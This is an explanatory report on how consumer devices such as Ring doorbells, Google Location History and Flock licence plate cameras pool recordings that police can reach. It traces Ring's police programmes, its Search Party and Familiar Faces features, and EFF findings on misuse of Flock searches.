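# How individually aligned consumer AI devices can add up to a surveillance system

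## What devices, fleets and pooled data are, and how police reach them

A video doorbell has a camera, a microphone and an internet connection. When someone presses the button or moves in front of it, it records a clip and alerts the resident's phone. Tens of millions of US households own one, according to *Ring Neighbors & NPSS*, a December 2021 civil-liberties audit of Ring, Amazon's doorbell company, by Friedman, Heydari and colleagues. Video doorbells, like phones, serve the people who buy them, but their cameras also record everyone else who comes near. Police in the United States have several ways to obtain what such devices record.

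Suppose a woman walks down a street where twelve houses have video doorbells. Many Ring models detect movement up to thirty feet away, and the auditors noted that Ring cameras can capture pedestrians, passing cars and the neighbours' yards, so most of the twelve probably record her. Each doorbell is working as intended. One owner wanted to know about parcels, another about a teenager coming home late, and neither is interested in four seconds of a stranger on the pavement. But when the clips are put in time order, they show which way she went, how fast, and which door she stopped at.

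A *device* is a consumer product that senses its surroundings and may run AI, such as a doorbell camera or a phone. Its *owner* is the person who bought it and whose settings it follows. The woman on the pavement is a *bystander*, someone the device records who neither owns it nor set it up. The *operator* is the company that runs the software and cloud storage behind the devices and decides what anyone can search. A *fleet* is all the devices that one operator or one shared system can reach. A fleet can form without anyone on the street intending to build one. 404 Media's *With Ring, American Consumers Built a Surveillance Dragnet* describes Ring as a network that homeowners have largely "deployed themselves".

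(Phones fit these terms a little awkwardly. A doorbell mostly records people other than its owner, while a phone's location record follows the owner around. The person whom police find through a phone is therefore usually an owner, though one who turned on a maps feature and had no thought of the police.)

Researchers who work on AI safety use "alignment" for the task of making a system do what people intend. *Per-device alignment* is a narrow version of it: a device does what its owner wants, within accepted rules, and the verdict rests on that device's behaviour alone. All twelve doorbells pass. If somebody uses the combined clips to follow the woman, that is a *fleet-level harm*, one that comes from the combination and that no inspection of a single doorbell would turn up. (The related term *compositional privacy harm* covers chains of lawful steps that carry information out of its original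 setting.)

### Central stores and fleet queries

*Pooling* means making data or detections from many separately owned devices searchable together. An operator can gather the records in one place or send the search to wherever they are stored.

The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes how Google's Location History worked until July 2025. More than 500 million users had turned the service on. It logged each phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres, and Google kept the results in "a single central repository" on its own servers. Because these records were all stored together, police could start from a place and ask who had been there. Police make such a request with a *geofence warrant*, a court order for data on every phone that was near a given place at a given time.

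In Chatrie's case the place was a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, which a man had robbed in May 2019. The warrant covered a circle with a radius of 150 metres around it. Google first had to produce location data, without names, for every phone inside the circle from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. Officers then shortened the list and received two hours of movements for the remaining phones, including movements outside the circle. After they shortened it again, Google handed over identifying information for three people, including Okello Chatrie. The first batch of data had included anyone else who was near the credit union in that hour with the service on.

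A *fleet query* is one search that goes out to many devices or their recordings and returns only the matches. Since 2025, Ring has run one called Search Party to find lost dogs. According to Ring's *Be a hero in your neighborhood*, when someone posts a missing dog in the Ring app, software checks saved video from participating outdoor cameras around that person's home. If a camera has recorded a similar dog, the camera's owner gets an alert. Amazon says the camera's owner sees the missing dog's photo next to the footage and can pass the information on or ignore the alert. The search expires after a few hours unless the dog's owner confirms that the dog is still missing.

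Permission to search a camera's recordings is separate from permission to share a clip. Ring asks owners each time before sharing a clip, but not before searching. Consumer Reports' *Ring Privacy and Security Settings You Should Check Right Now* found that Search Party is on by default and scans footage without a fresh request, although owners can switch it off for some or all of their cameras. People who are filmed have no say in either the searching or the sharing. Ring states that Search Party does not use AI to identify people, but Consumer Reports noted that civil-liberties groups worry it could later be used to track them.

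Ring also assures owners that it shares nothing automatically. That can be true even while a search runs over a whole neighbourhood's video, because owners' saved video is on the operator's servers rather than in their homes. Search Party works only on saved video, which requires a Ring subscription. Under Ring's long-standing default, the company's cloud services can access that video, according to Ring's *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026). The software can therefore compare a clip with the photo without moving the clip, and send out a short message if the two match. That message contains what the searcher wanted to know, which is that something of this description was in front of this camera at this time.

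The comparison could in principle run on a chip inside the camera, with the same result. A fleet query depends on whether someone other than the owner can search the footage and get results, wherever it is stored.

Encryption can prevent that, depending on who holds the keys. With *end-to-end encryption*, only the owner's devices hold them, so the operator stores video it cannot view. Ring offers this as an option, but features that need Ring to process the video, such as its Video Search, do not work with it. In August 2026 Ring was also rolling out a new default, Throw Away the Key Encryption, which lets its servers use the keys for 24 hours to run the features active on the account. Ring then deletes its copy of the keys and can process older video only if the owner's app supplies them again.

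### Five routes to the police

Police can ask owners for recordings, compel the operator to hand them over, receive them from the operator in an emergency, search a database they share with others, or buy data. These routes differ in who decides whether police get the data, but none lets a bystander agree or refuse.

When police ask for footage, the camera's owner decides whether to share it. Police currently ask Ring users through Community Requests, in which a local police or fire department posts a notice in Ring's neighbourhood app with details of the incident, a time range and a map of the area. According to Ring's *Getting started with Community Requests*, users inside the area get an alert and can send clips or do nothing. The department does not learn who saw the request and ignored it. If an owner sends a clip, Ring automatically attaches their home and email addresses, and the owner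 cannot take the clip back afterwards. Officers can also go door to door, and Friedman and colleagues mention that some departments keep registries of camera owners for this purpose. In either case, the owner consents to the release, and other people who appear in the clip have no part in the decision.

To compel the operator to hand over data, police need a legal demand, usually a warrant or a subpoena. A *search warrant* is a court's permission to search for evidence. Officers must show probable cause, roughly a good reason to believe the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and the warrant must specify what they may search for. A *subpoena* is a binding demand for information or documents, usually issued "without any substantive review by a judge or ...", in the words of Ring's *Law Enforcement Information Requests in 2020* (2021). Which one police need depends partly on statute. The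 Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs police access to what online services hold for their customers. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022) explains that the Act sometimes lets the government obtain even the content of a customer's files with a subpoena or a lesser court order, provided the customer gets notice.

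Ring's own rule is stricter than that. Under its law enforcement guidelines as of July 2026, Ring releases video only on a warrant, which a judge must approve. It can release account details such as a name, an address and billing information on a subpoena, and that decision lies mostly with whoever issues the subpoena. Ring has some room to resist. For example, it says it would object to a subpoena for the location of every Ring device in a city. It also notifies the account owner before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids notice or there is a clear sign of illegal conduct. The guidelines don't provide for notifying the people in the footage. If the owner has switched on end-to-end encryption, Ring can't supply viewable video even if police have a warrant, so they have to serve the owner instead, as Consumer Reports points out.

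Police use this route for geofence warrants too, but they do not yet know whose data they want. Chatrie could contest the search of his location record only after prosecutors had charged him.

In an emergency, the operator may give police recordings without a court order. The U.S. Code (2010) allows this when a provider believes "in good faith" that a danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay, and FindLaw's later copy of the statute has the same wording. The operator decides whether the situation qualifies, and no judge reviews that decision beforehand. Police send Ring these requests through the same online portal they use for warrants, by selecting an emergency button. Ring normally tells the account owner afterwards, but it may not if it thinks notice would create danger or be counterproductive. As with warrants, the guidelines don't provide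 for notifying anyone else on the recording.

Police can search a shared database without having to request the data. The main example is the *licence plate reader*, a camera that logs each passing car's plate, with the time and place, in a searchable database. The Congressional Research Service's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2025) describes fixed readers on light poles, traffic lights and bridges, and mobile ones on police cars and privately contracted vehicles. Both public bodies and private companies keep these databases. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites a crowdsourced map with more than 137,000 readers across the United States at the end of August 2026, over 80% of them attributed to one company, Flock Safety. Most plate readers are not consumer products, but they are relevant here because police already search their pooled records every day, as critics fear will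 happen with doorbell cameras.

The officer decides what to search for, within whatever rules the police department and the database's operator have set. Usually no judge reviews the search first. A driver can stay out of the database only by not driving past the cameras.

Lipton (2023), in *Neighborhood Watch Out*, reported that police were also using a product called Fusus to bring privately owned cameras into their real-time surveillance networks. The owner may decide only once, when joining, and after that the police can look without asking. Friedman and colleagues considered this kind of direct access more serious than Ring's requests, because an owner has to act on each request.

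Lastly, police and other agencies can buy data. Phone apps for maps, weather, fast food and ride-hailing all collect location, and some of it ends up with data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. The Congressional Research Service's overview of the 1986 act mentions the government buying access, through a broker, to location data that originated with a service provider. The buyer and seller agree on the sale by contract, without a judge's approval or notice to the people the data describes. The phone's owner allowed the collection by tapping "allow" in an app, but is unlikely to connect that with a government purchase. People who appear in the data without having installed the app were never asked for permission.

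### What different kinds of evidence can show

Much of what is known about pooling comes from the companies' own product pages, policies, technical papers and occasional audits. These documents are good evidence of what a company built, promised or withdrew, and when, but poor evidence of the consequences. For example, Friedman and colleagues found that once an officer has downloaded a clip, Ring has no control over it, and neither Ring nor the camera's owner knows how long the department keeps it or what it does with it.

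Search logs from plate reader systems are better evidence of actual use, because they record who searched, when, and the reason given. They don't show whether that reason was the real one, or what the officer did next. Other measurements, such as camera counts, crime rates and opinion polls, give a sense of scale. It is harder to tell from them whether cameras reduce crime, since a neighbourhood that buys cameras may differ from its neighbours in many other ways.

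Theoretical work can prove that acceptable parts can combine into a harmful whole under stated assumptions, but it doesn't show how often this happens. In controlled experiments on a similar question, researchers can run the same AI agents alone and together and attribute the difference to the combination, though a software agent in a simulated task differs from a real doorbell. Arguments about what owners, operators and lawmakers owe to bystanders add no new observations and are only as good as their premises. Statutes, court rulings and contracts establish what police and companies are allowed to do, but other evidence is needed to show whether they comply.

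Comparing a system before and after a design change is the most direct test of whether a technical choice blocks pooling. In July 2025, Google moved Location History from its servers to users' own phones. Users can still use the data, but Google told the Supreme Court that it can no longer answer geofence warrants for it. The Court said only that the change "apparently" has this effect.

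## The history of Ring doorbells and the police

Google stopped one flow of data to the police by moving the data off its servers. Ring has changed its police programmes more often and less consistently. It built a tool that let police request owners' footage, shut it in January 2024 and launched a successor in September 2025. A month later it announced a link with Flock Safety, a plate reader company, but cancelled the link before anyone used it. Over the same months Ring added two AI features to its cameras, one that searches a neighbourhood's recordings for a lost dog and one that recognises faces.

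### Camera giveaways and the first requests

Amazon bought Ring in 2018. Ring sells cameras and runs Neighbors, an app where residents can post about local crime and safety even if they don't own a Ring camera. In *Building Better Communities Together* (2019), Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, wrote that police in some neighbourhoods used the app to talk to residents and "enlist their help" with active investigations.

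Local authorities also helped put the cameras on houses. In August 2019 The Verge, in an article copied on the site Techyes, cited reports that city councils had subsidised Ring cameras and that police departments had given them away at neighbourhood watch meetings. Ring told The Verge that it offered training to the agencies using its police portal and asked to see their press releases before they went out. A department that joined the portal could therefore end up promoting the cameras as well as requesting their recordings.

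In the early version of the request tool, Ring emailed camera owners on an officer's behalf. Ring told departments in a fact sheet that they could not see how many owners had received a request, who had declined, or who had opted out of future ones, so an owner could refuse without an officer finding out. Ring's *Fact Sheet Neighbors Public Safety Service* (2020) has the same rule for the programme's later form, which opened app accounts to public safety agencies in general. Ring has kept that protection in every later version, including after it moved the requests from email into the app under the name Request for Assistance.

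### Footage released without the owner's consent

In a letter to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts on 1 July 2022, Amazon disclosed that Ring had given police video without the owner's consent 11 times that year. Fortune (2022) reported that Amazon had never published such a figure before. Brian Huseman, Amazon's vice president for public policy, wrote that in each case Ring had "made a good-faith determination" that someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those are the terms of the emergency exception in federal law. Huseman did not identify the videos, so nobody outside Ring and the police could check whether the emergencies were real. The count covers only about half a year and is best read as a minimum.

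Markey told The Intercept (2022) that Amazon and Ring had lost the benefit of the doubt. He pointed to an earlier admission that Ring had no policies restricting how police could use its customers' footage or stopping them from keeping it forever. Wroclawski, who covers home devices for Consumer Reports, noted that other makers of security cameras also drew criticism that year for releasing video in this way.

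Legal demands are a far larger source of footage than emergencies. Ring's *Law Enforcement Information Requests* lists 536 search warrants, 162 subpoenas and 9 other court orders for 2019. For 2020, Ring reported 1,610 warrants, 260 subpoenas and 14 court orders. According to a TechCrunch report reprinted by the privacy news site PogoWasRight, the total rose about 65% to 3,147 in 2021, and over 85% of those demands were warrants. Police also asked Ring 2,774 times that year to preserve an account's data, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Ring keeps the data for up to 90 days, or longer if police get an extension, so that it isn't lost while they seek an order.

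From January to June 2023, the latest period with figures in press coverage, Ring received more than 2,000 government requests and handed over video in 40% of cases, according to a Gizmodo article copied on the site Gizmode. If that is right, Ring released video in at least 800 cases, compared with 11 emergency disclosures in roughly the first half of 2022.

Ring was selling more cameras throughout this period, so the rise in demands doesn't show that police became more likely to seek any particular camera's video. The number of demands also overstates how often police obtained data, because Ring supplied nothing in response to 634 of the 1,610 warrants in 2020, or 39%, up from 21% in 2019. Ring may have objected to some of those warrants, while others may have lacked enough information to locate the records, which is another reason Ring rejects demands.

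### Requests end in 2024 and return through Axon

In January 2024, Ring shut down Request for Assistance, which had let police ask every Ring owner in an area for footage with one message. Techdirt's *Ring Breaks Up With Law Enforcement* (2024) offered a commercial explanation, that Ring had come to value the public's trust more than the goodwill of police departments. That may be true, but Ring's spokesperson gave Gizmodo no reason. The title also slightly overstates the change, because police could still get warrants, declare emergencies and ask owners for footage in person.

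They got it back about nineteen months later. Siminoff, who had left Ring, returned to run it in 2025, and that April Ring announced a partnership with Axon. WBUR's *Ring says police partnerships help solve crimes* (2025) describes Axon as the company behind the TASER and police body cameras. Axon also runs Axon Evidence, where police departments store digital evidence online.

In July, before the new tool was live, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, published *Amazon Ring Cashes in on Techno-Authoritarianism and Mass Surveillance* (2025) on its Deeplinks blog, accusing Ring of undoing its own reforms. The group also warned of a planned feature through which police could ask owners for live video. That feature has not appeared in Ring's published descriptions of its police tools, and Amazon told Markey in November 2025 that Ring had no mechanism for giving police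 live views.

Ring began rolling out Community Requests on 4 September 2025, presenting it as a faster version of officers going door to door (Ring, 2025). An investigator writes the request in Axon Evidence, and Ring reviews it before publication. According to Ring's *Community Request*, the company rejects requests about vague "suspicious activity". Descriptions of suspects must include two distinctive features, such as clothing or a vehicle, not just race, height, age and sex. A request can cover up to 12 hours of footage, and owners have 60 days to respond.

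When police request footage from an area, an owner who wants to help can search their own recordings by typing a phrase such as "blue sedan". This is close to a fleet query, in which one search runs across many cameras, except that each owner runs the search and chooses which clips to send. An owner can decide not to send a clip of a neighbour's child, for example, and the police never learn that the clip exists.

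Clips from separate houses are stored together in Axon Evidence, where the department that requested them controls access. Consumer Reports' *Can Federal Law Enforcement Access Your Ring Doorbell Videos?* (2026) reports that, according to Ring, owners cannot stop a department from passing their clips to others. This weakens Ring's rule that only local agencies can post requests and no federal agency can join, because a federal agency can still receive the footage from a local department that collected it.

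Ring's main example of the tool in use is the shooting near Brown University in December 2025. According to Ring (2026), Providence police posted a request, and within hours seven neighbours had shared 168 videos. One video led to a new witness, who helped police identify the suspect's vehicle and solve the case. This is the company's account of its own product, but it is specific and describes a real benefit. Seven people chose to share an average of 24 videos each, and anyone else who walked past their cameras around that time may now be in a police evidence store.

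The number of agencies with accounts in the app kept growing, even during the period when they could not send requests for footage. Amazon counted 2,161 law enforcement agencies in a July 2022 letter. By November 2025 it counted 2,723 police departments, about a quarter more, though the two counts may not use the same definition. It also counted 626 fire departments, 43 animal services and 184 other bodies, including some theatre groups. Police departments also need an Axon Evidence account to send Community Requests, so the number that can ask for footage is probably smaller. Departments were still joining in 2026. In August, *Fond du Lac Police offering "Ring Neighbors" platform* (Raflik, 2026) reported that police in Fond du Lac, Wisconsin, had signed up. The following month, Eastern Eye's *Amazon’s Ring Takes Aim at Neighbourhood WhatsApp Groups* (2026) covered an expansion of Ring's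 neighbourhood features in Britain.

### Search Party and its default setting

Community Requests relies on owners to check their own footage, whereas Search Party, the lost-dog search that Ring launched in October 2025, has software check the footage before asking the owner. According to Ring's *Keeping your community safe with Search Party*, a search starts from a Lost Dog Post in the Ring app and covers saved video from participating outdoor cameras nearby.

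At first only Ring camera owners could start a search. Amazon later opened searches to anyone in the United States with the app, so a person can start one without contributing a camera.

Search Party is on by default, so a camera takes part if its owner has cloud recording and has never changed the setting, even if the owner has never heard of the feature. To turn it off, the owner opens the Ring app, taps the menu, then Control Center, then Search Party, and disables "Search for Lost Pets". Owners can also withdraw individual cameras using the pet icon beside each one. Engadget's *Here's how to disable Ring's creepy Search Party feature* called the process fairly easy, while a congressman who wrote to Ring in February 2026 complained that it took six steps. Both descriptions seem fair, but the number of steps matters only to owners who know the setting exists.

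The same menu has a switch for Fire Watch, which looks for smoke and flames. Fire Watch starts when Watch Duty, a non-profit that tracks wildfires, reports a fire near the camera. Here the owner has to agree to sharing for each fire. If they do, the camera sends Watch Duty still images with its location and the time for 24 hours, unless the owner extends the period. Watch Duty may put the images on a public map, and Ring warns that anything already public may stay public.

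Amazon says Search Party has brought home more than one dog a day, and its chief executive gave a figure of 99 dogs in 90 days. Neighbors receives more than one million lost or found pet reports a year, so that is about one reunion for every 2,500 reports. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Ring, because the reports include found animals and pets other than dogs, and many people who posted never started a search. It still shows that the software will have scanned a great many recordings for each dog it found.

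### The Super Bowl advertisement and the cancelled Flock link

On 8 February 2026, Ring promoted Search Party in a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement. It showed a network of cameras finding a lost dog, which many viewers saw as a surveillance network. Four days later, Ring and Flock Safety cancelled a project unrelated to Search Party, and people have confused the two stories since.

Ring and Flock's project dated from October 2025 and drew immediate criticism, including Techdirt's *Ring, Flock Safety Join Forces To Expand Law Enforcement Surveillance Networks* (2025). Under the plan the companies described, police departments that used Flock's software could have sent Community Requests from it, much as Axon's customers already could. Owners would still have chosen whether to send anything. The plan did not include making doorbell recordings searchable through Flock.

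Critics still had reasons to worry. Flock's plate readers already let police follow a car from camera to camera, and its customers would have been able to combine those records with doorbell clips that people volunteered. Other agencies might also have seen the clips. Flock said it gave no "direct access" to any agency of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). But Consumer Reports cited research by Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, who found that such agencies had briefly had access through a pilot programme and had also obtained data through local police.

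None of this happened with Ring footage. Ring announced the cancellation on 12 February, saying the work would have taken "significantly more time and resources than anticipated". It added that the link had never launched and that no customer videos had gone to Flock. Flock Safety's *Flock and Ring Cancel Announced Community Requests Integration* (2026) confirms both points. The campaign group Fight for the Future was expressing a fear about a product that nobody used when its *Ring = ICE* described the partnership as "making every doorbell and porch a tool of ICE surveillance".

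The companies' reasons for cancelling are less certain. Markey (2026) mentioned his years of oversight and the public backlash to the advertisement. But Fortune (2026) pointed out that Search Party had nothing to do with Flock and that Ring did not mention the advertisement in its announcement. The backlash probably played a part, but the only evidence for this is the timing. Ring kept Community Requests and its partnership with Axon.

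### The leaked email

A week after the cancellation, 404 Media's *Leaked Email Suggests Ring Plans to Expand ‘Search Party’ Surveillance Beyond Dogs* reported on an email Siminoff had sent to all Ring employees in early October 2025, soon after Search Party launched. He told them that Ring had introduced the feature "first for finding dogs", and that the company would expand it, or features like it, to "zero out crime in neighborhoods". Ring replied that Search Party does not process human biometrics, which are body measurements, such as the shape of a face, that can identify a person.

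The reply and the email are consistent, because Ring was describing how Search Party works now and Siminoff was describing what he hoped it would become. The email is good evidence that Siminoff saw the dog search as a first step, but it included no design or date, so it is weak evidence of any particular product. A search aimed at crime also wouldn't need biometrics. Software that can look for a brown dog with a white chest could be adapted to look for a red jacket or a grey van, and Ring already lets owners search their own recordings for a "person with a package". However, Ring's published instructions for Search Party cover only dogs and wildfires.

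Krishnamoorthi (2026), an Illinois congressman, quoted the email in a letter to Siminoff on 26 February. He asked for documents on any actual or potential use of Search Party to identify individuals, and for any contracts between Ring and federal agencies. He objected that the feature relied on "only passive consent from the camera owner" and that neighbours might not know about it. He also wrote of a "24/7 surveillance network", which overstated how the feature works. Popular Science's *How the Ring Search Party feature works* explains that the software analyses saved, motion-triggered clips, not live feeds. The difference is small for someone walking past the camera, because their movement triggers a clip.

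### Familiar Faces and the people at the door

Ring's Familiar Faces feature processes human biometrics. Ring began rolling it out in the United States and Canada in December 2025. Owners can name people who often appear on their camera, and then get alerts such as "Emma at Front Door" instead of "person detected". Unlike Search Party, Familiar Faces is off by default.

The two defaults look inconsistent, and neither offers bystanders much reassurance. Search Party covers a whole neighbourhood without identifying people, while Familiar Faces identifies people but, according to Ring, only for the camera's owner. Critics fear that the two could be combined to search a neighbourhood for a particular face. Ring has not announced such a feature, but if it did, bystanders would have no say under either default, because the owner controls both settings.

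Markey asked Amazon how Ring would obtain informed consent from everyone whose biometric data its devices captured, including passers-by, delivery workers and guests. In a letter he signed on 21 November, Huseman replied that customers agree to use Ring's products in line with the law (Ring, 2025). When they turn the feature on, the app shows them a reminder that the law may require them to obtain consent. Markey also asked how Amazon would notify people approaching a house with the feature, and Huseman referred him to the same answer.

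So the duty passes to the owner, who can ask a sister or a regular babysitter but can hardly ask a stranger before the camera records them. The software also stores reference data for faces that the owner never names. Huseman wrote that it removes this data after 30 days. The data for a named face stays until the owner deletes it.

Deletion works the same way. Markey asked whether people other than owners could have Amazon delete recordings of them, and Huseman told him that they should contact the device's owner. Consider a courier who delivers to a hundred houses in a day. She would have to find out which of them had Ring cameras, and which of those had Familiar Faces switched on, and then write to each owner separately. Amazon runs the software and the storage for all of those cameras, yet it offers her no single place to ask. (Huseman's reason was that owners are best placed to find the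 videos in which a person appears. That is plausible for one visit to one house, and much less so for a hundred.)

Huseman wrote that Ring does not share biometric data through the Neighbors service for public agencies. When Markey asked whether Amazon shares such data with law enforcement at all, voluntarily or under a legal demand, Huseman did not answer yes or no and referred the senator to Ring's guidelines.

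In June 2026 a Virginia man sued Amazon over Ring's facial recognition feature, alleging that it gathers and stores people's data without their consent (Miller, *Amazon sued over Ring facial recognition technology*, 2026). *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent* (Hale, 2026) describes the case as a class action. The allegation is close to what Huseman had already told Markey, that Ring leaves it to owners to obtain whatever consent the law requires.

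### Where each feature stood in December 2026

Ring has given owners more settings over the years, including a new default form of encryption that it began to phase in from September 2026. The table lists who could refuse at each step. It has no column for bystanders because Ring gave them no way to refuse any of these features.

| Feature | Status | Who could refuse, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Police requests by email, later Request for Assistance | Withdrawn in January 2024 | The owner could opt out of requests or decline each one |
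| Community Requests, through Axon | In use since September 2025 | Ring can reject a request before publishing it; the owner can hide requests or ignore each one, but cannot take back a clip |
| Emergency disclosure to police | In use | Ring decides; the owner usually hears afterwards |
| Disclosure under a warrant | In use | A judge can refuse the warrant and Ring can object to it; an owner who has already turned on end-to-end encryption leaves Ring with no viewable video to give |
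| Search Party for lost dogs | In use, on by default, United States only | The owner can switch off the search for each camera, then ignore each alert |
| Fire Watch | In use, on by default | The owner can switch off detection, and must agree to share images for each fire |
| Familiar Faces | In use, off by default | The owner can leave it off, or delete faces later |
| Link between Community Requests and Flock | Planned, cancelled in February 2026, never live | The owner could have ignored each request |
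| Police requests for live video | Critics reported a plan in July 2025; Ring had no such mechanism in November 2025 | No published design |
| Search Party for crime | An aim in the founder's leaked email; never live | No published design |

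## What search logs show about shared licence plate cameras

Flock Safety, whose planned link with Ring never went live, already runs the kind of shared camera network that critics feared doorbells would become. Thousands of police departments pay for Flock cameras to photograph cars passing through their own towns, and an officer in one town can often search the cameras of thousands of others. The system logs every search, and police records are often open to public request, so journalists and researchers have obtained millions of log entries. This makes Flock's network the best-documented case of separately bought cameras becoming one searchable system.

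A shared network of licence plate cameras differs from a fleet of doorbells because most of the cameras serve police from the start. Fortune (2026) reports that homeowners' associations made up more than 40% of Flock's business four years in, before police contracts came to dominate. Shops and shopping malls have cameras too. But a police department that buys cameras expects police to search them, while a homeowner might well be surprised by a police search of their doorbell. Both systems can turn local cameras into a national network. A council that approves cameras to catch local car thieves has not obviously agreed to help a school in another state check where its pupils live.

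### How Flock's sharing works

According to the University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), software turns each photograph into text and stores it in Flock's central database. Officers can search by plate, colour, make or details such as a roof rack or bumper sticker. Each customer's cameras form a "network", and the customer decides who else may search it.

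Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a statement by its chief executive, Garrett Langley, describes how police departments can share their camera networks. A department can share with another department that it picks, which is called one-to-one sharing, with every agency within a certain distance or in the same state, or with nobody. National Lookup lets police search for a complete plate number across every department that has joined. Private customers can pass their data to police but can't search police cameras.

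404 Media's *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool* reports that an agency may search nationally only if it also shares its own data. A small department that wants national reach in case of a kidnapping therefore has to open its cameras to all the other members, whose searches may have nothing to do with kidnapping. Each department that joins for this reason makes the shared data more useful to the next one.

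One-to-one links can also add up to something close to a national pool. Flock switched off National Lookup for California agencies in March 2025 because state law restricts sharing across state lines. But *Public Policy vs. Private Sharing*, published by Have I Been Flocked, a campaign site that collects search logs, found police in El Cajon, California, searching 3,584 networks through one-to-one links. That is about ten times the number of California agencies in the site's data.

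An officer has to give a reason before running a search. Flock then records the search in the audits of the officer's department and every agency whose cameras the search covered. Each entry lists the officer, agency, time, plate, reason and number of networks and cameras searched, but not the results. Because Flock copies the entry so widely, a records request to one small-town department can return searches by police from all over the country.

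Estimates of the network's size mostly agree. The Pew Research Center article *What We Know* (Seets, 2026) puts it at more than 100,000 cameras. DeFlock The USA campaigns against the cameras, but its *Flock's Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026) supports the company's figure. The group found 123,638 Flock cameras in service in a researcher's dataset and explained that a higher published total included devices Flock didn't build.

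In *The 250,000+ Camera "City-Wide" Network*, van Pelt, who runs Have I Been Flocked, describes an unusual log entry from October 2025 that lists 257,806 devices in a single search. According to a note in the entry, this was due to a bug, and nobody viewed data from the extra devices. Van Pelt infers that the total included shops' cameras, which is possible, but one faulty entry is weak evidence.

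Flock Safety's *Is Flock Mass Surveillance?* (2026) argues that the company's licence plate readers "do not and cannot track vehicles", because each takes an image of a car at a single point in time. That is a fair description of one camera, but a plate search puts the images from many cameras in order and can show a car's route, much as the clips from twelve doorbells can show a woman's route down a street. The more cameras the car passed, the more complete the route is.

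### Protests, slurs and school addresses

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) used public records requests to obtain logs of more than 12 million searches made by more than 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. It found that more than 50 federal, state and local agencies had run hundreds of searches whose stated reason mentioned a protest or something related. Nineteen of them searched in connection with the "No Kings" rallies, mass protests held across the country in June and October 2025. Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, ran at least 38 protest searches over the period. Often the only reason an officer gave was the word "protest".

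The searches served different purposes. An officer in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 of them to protect protesters, after a tip that someone meant to cause harm during protests. Police in Tempe, Arizona, seem to have searched for any red vehicle recorded during a certain period, and gave a No Kings protest as the reason. Delaware State Police searched nine times in connection with an animal-rights group. EFF accepts that some searches may have concerned real crimes, but objects that police could search for a suspect only because the cameras had recorded everyone who drove to the protest.

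Smalley reported the study for the news site The Record in *Flock Safety cameras used to monitor protesters, rights group finds*, and Flock Safety did not immediately respond. In its 2026 reply, the company said that only 19 of about 3,900 agencies, or roughly 0.48%, had run protest searches, and that the word "protest" in a log does not prove that police were after peaceful protesters. Flock is right about the word "protest", but 19 is the wrong number because it covers only the agencies that searched around the No Kings protests. EFF's full count of more than 50 agencies gives about 1.3%, which is still small.

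In another study, EFF checked search logs from June 2024 to October 2025 for references to Romani people. It found hundreds of searches, by more than 80 agencies, that gave a slur or the word "roma" as a reason, and many of these mentioned no crime. EFF excluded searches for "Romanian" and one agency that explained the word was somebody's name.

Police in Palos Heights, Illinois, told EFF that their roughly two dozen searches using the slur all belonged to one investigation of fraudulent contracting, but accepted that the language was inappropriate. Fairfax County police in Virginia, who had run more than 150 such searches, defended theirs, saying that detectives had to use terms already attached to other agencies' case files. The most worrying example is from Grand Prairie, Texas, because police there combined the slur with a tool for picking out a group. They entered it six times while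 using Convoy, a feature that finds vehicles travelling together.

Flock Safety called the use of slurs wrong and blamed poor training and supervision, not the technology. It calculated that even 1,000 such searches would be less than 0.01% of the 12 million. That percentage is rough, because the 12 million cover only the later part of the period in which EFF looked for slurs, but the searches were certainly rare. An officer could type a slur into any police database, but because this one was shared, thousands of other departments received these entries in their own audits. EFF found no sign that any of them had objected.

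EFF's 2026 follow-up covers more routine searches. School police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether students lived in the district, which enrolls about 6,000. These made up over half of the department's searches. A spokesperson defended the practice, saying the schools are highly sought after and families lie about their addresses. Elsewhere, 26 agencies ran searches because of noise complaints, and several logged job applications or background checks as the reason.

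Some of these entries are misleading. Police in Davidson, North Carolina, had logged "Employment Background", but their chief told EFF that the officer was investigating a possible breach of a protective order, which a background check had turned up. Flock's general position is that each city should decide whether such uses are acceptable.

EFF's examples also show how far a single search can reach:

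| Reason in the log | Agency | Networks searched |
|---|---|---|
| A slur and the word "scam" | Lake County Sheriff, Illinois | 1,233 |
| "KINGS DAY PROTEST" | Beaumont police, Texas | 1,774 |
| School residency | Buford school police, Georgia | More than 5,800 in some searches |
| "protest veh." | Lubbock police, Texas | 5,966 |
| "EMPLOYMENT" | Little Elm police, Texas | 6,306 |

Flock's percentages measure how many agencies or searches were at fault, but not how many agencies supplied the data. Two searches for one Tennessee plate in Lubbock covered nearly 6,000 networks, and the departments that run them could not judge the reason beforehand. EFF found that agencies commonly search thousands of networks even when they have no reason to think the car has left the area. So a small share of bad searches can still involve most of the agencies that share data.

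### Border Patrol and the cameras of Washington State

Washington State restricts its police from helping with civil immigration enforcement. In July 2025, researchers at the University of Washington Center for Human Rights asked 48 of the state's law enforcement agencies for their Flock audits and sharing settings, and 35 jurisdictions supplied records. The researchers checked who had searched each agency's cameras against who the agency had agreed to share with.

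At least eight agencies had opened their networks directly to the US Border Patrol at some point in 2025, which the researchers called the "front door". At least ten other police departments had not explicitly authorised Border Patrol, but its searches appeared in their audits, which the researchers called the "back door". Between May and August 2025, Border Patrol ran thousands of searches that covered Washington cameras, for reasons that included "immigration", "narcotics trafficking" and simply "investigation".

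The "side door" was a local officer searching on behalf of a federal agency. On 23 May 2025, someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches across 89 networks, giving "ICE" as the reason. The researchers thought these searches almost certainly broke Washington state law. Police in other states also ran thousands of searches of Washington cameras for reasons such as "ICE" or "immigration". Many of those officers may have been acting legally under their own states' laws.

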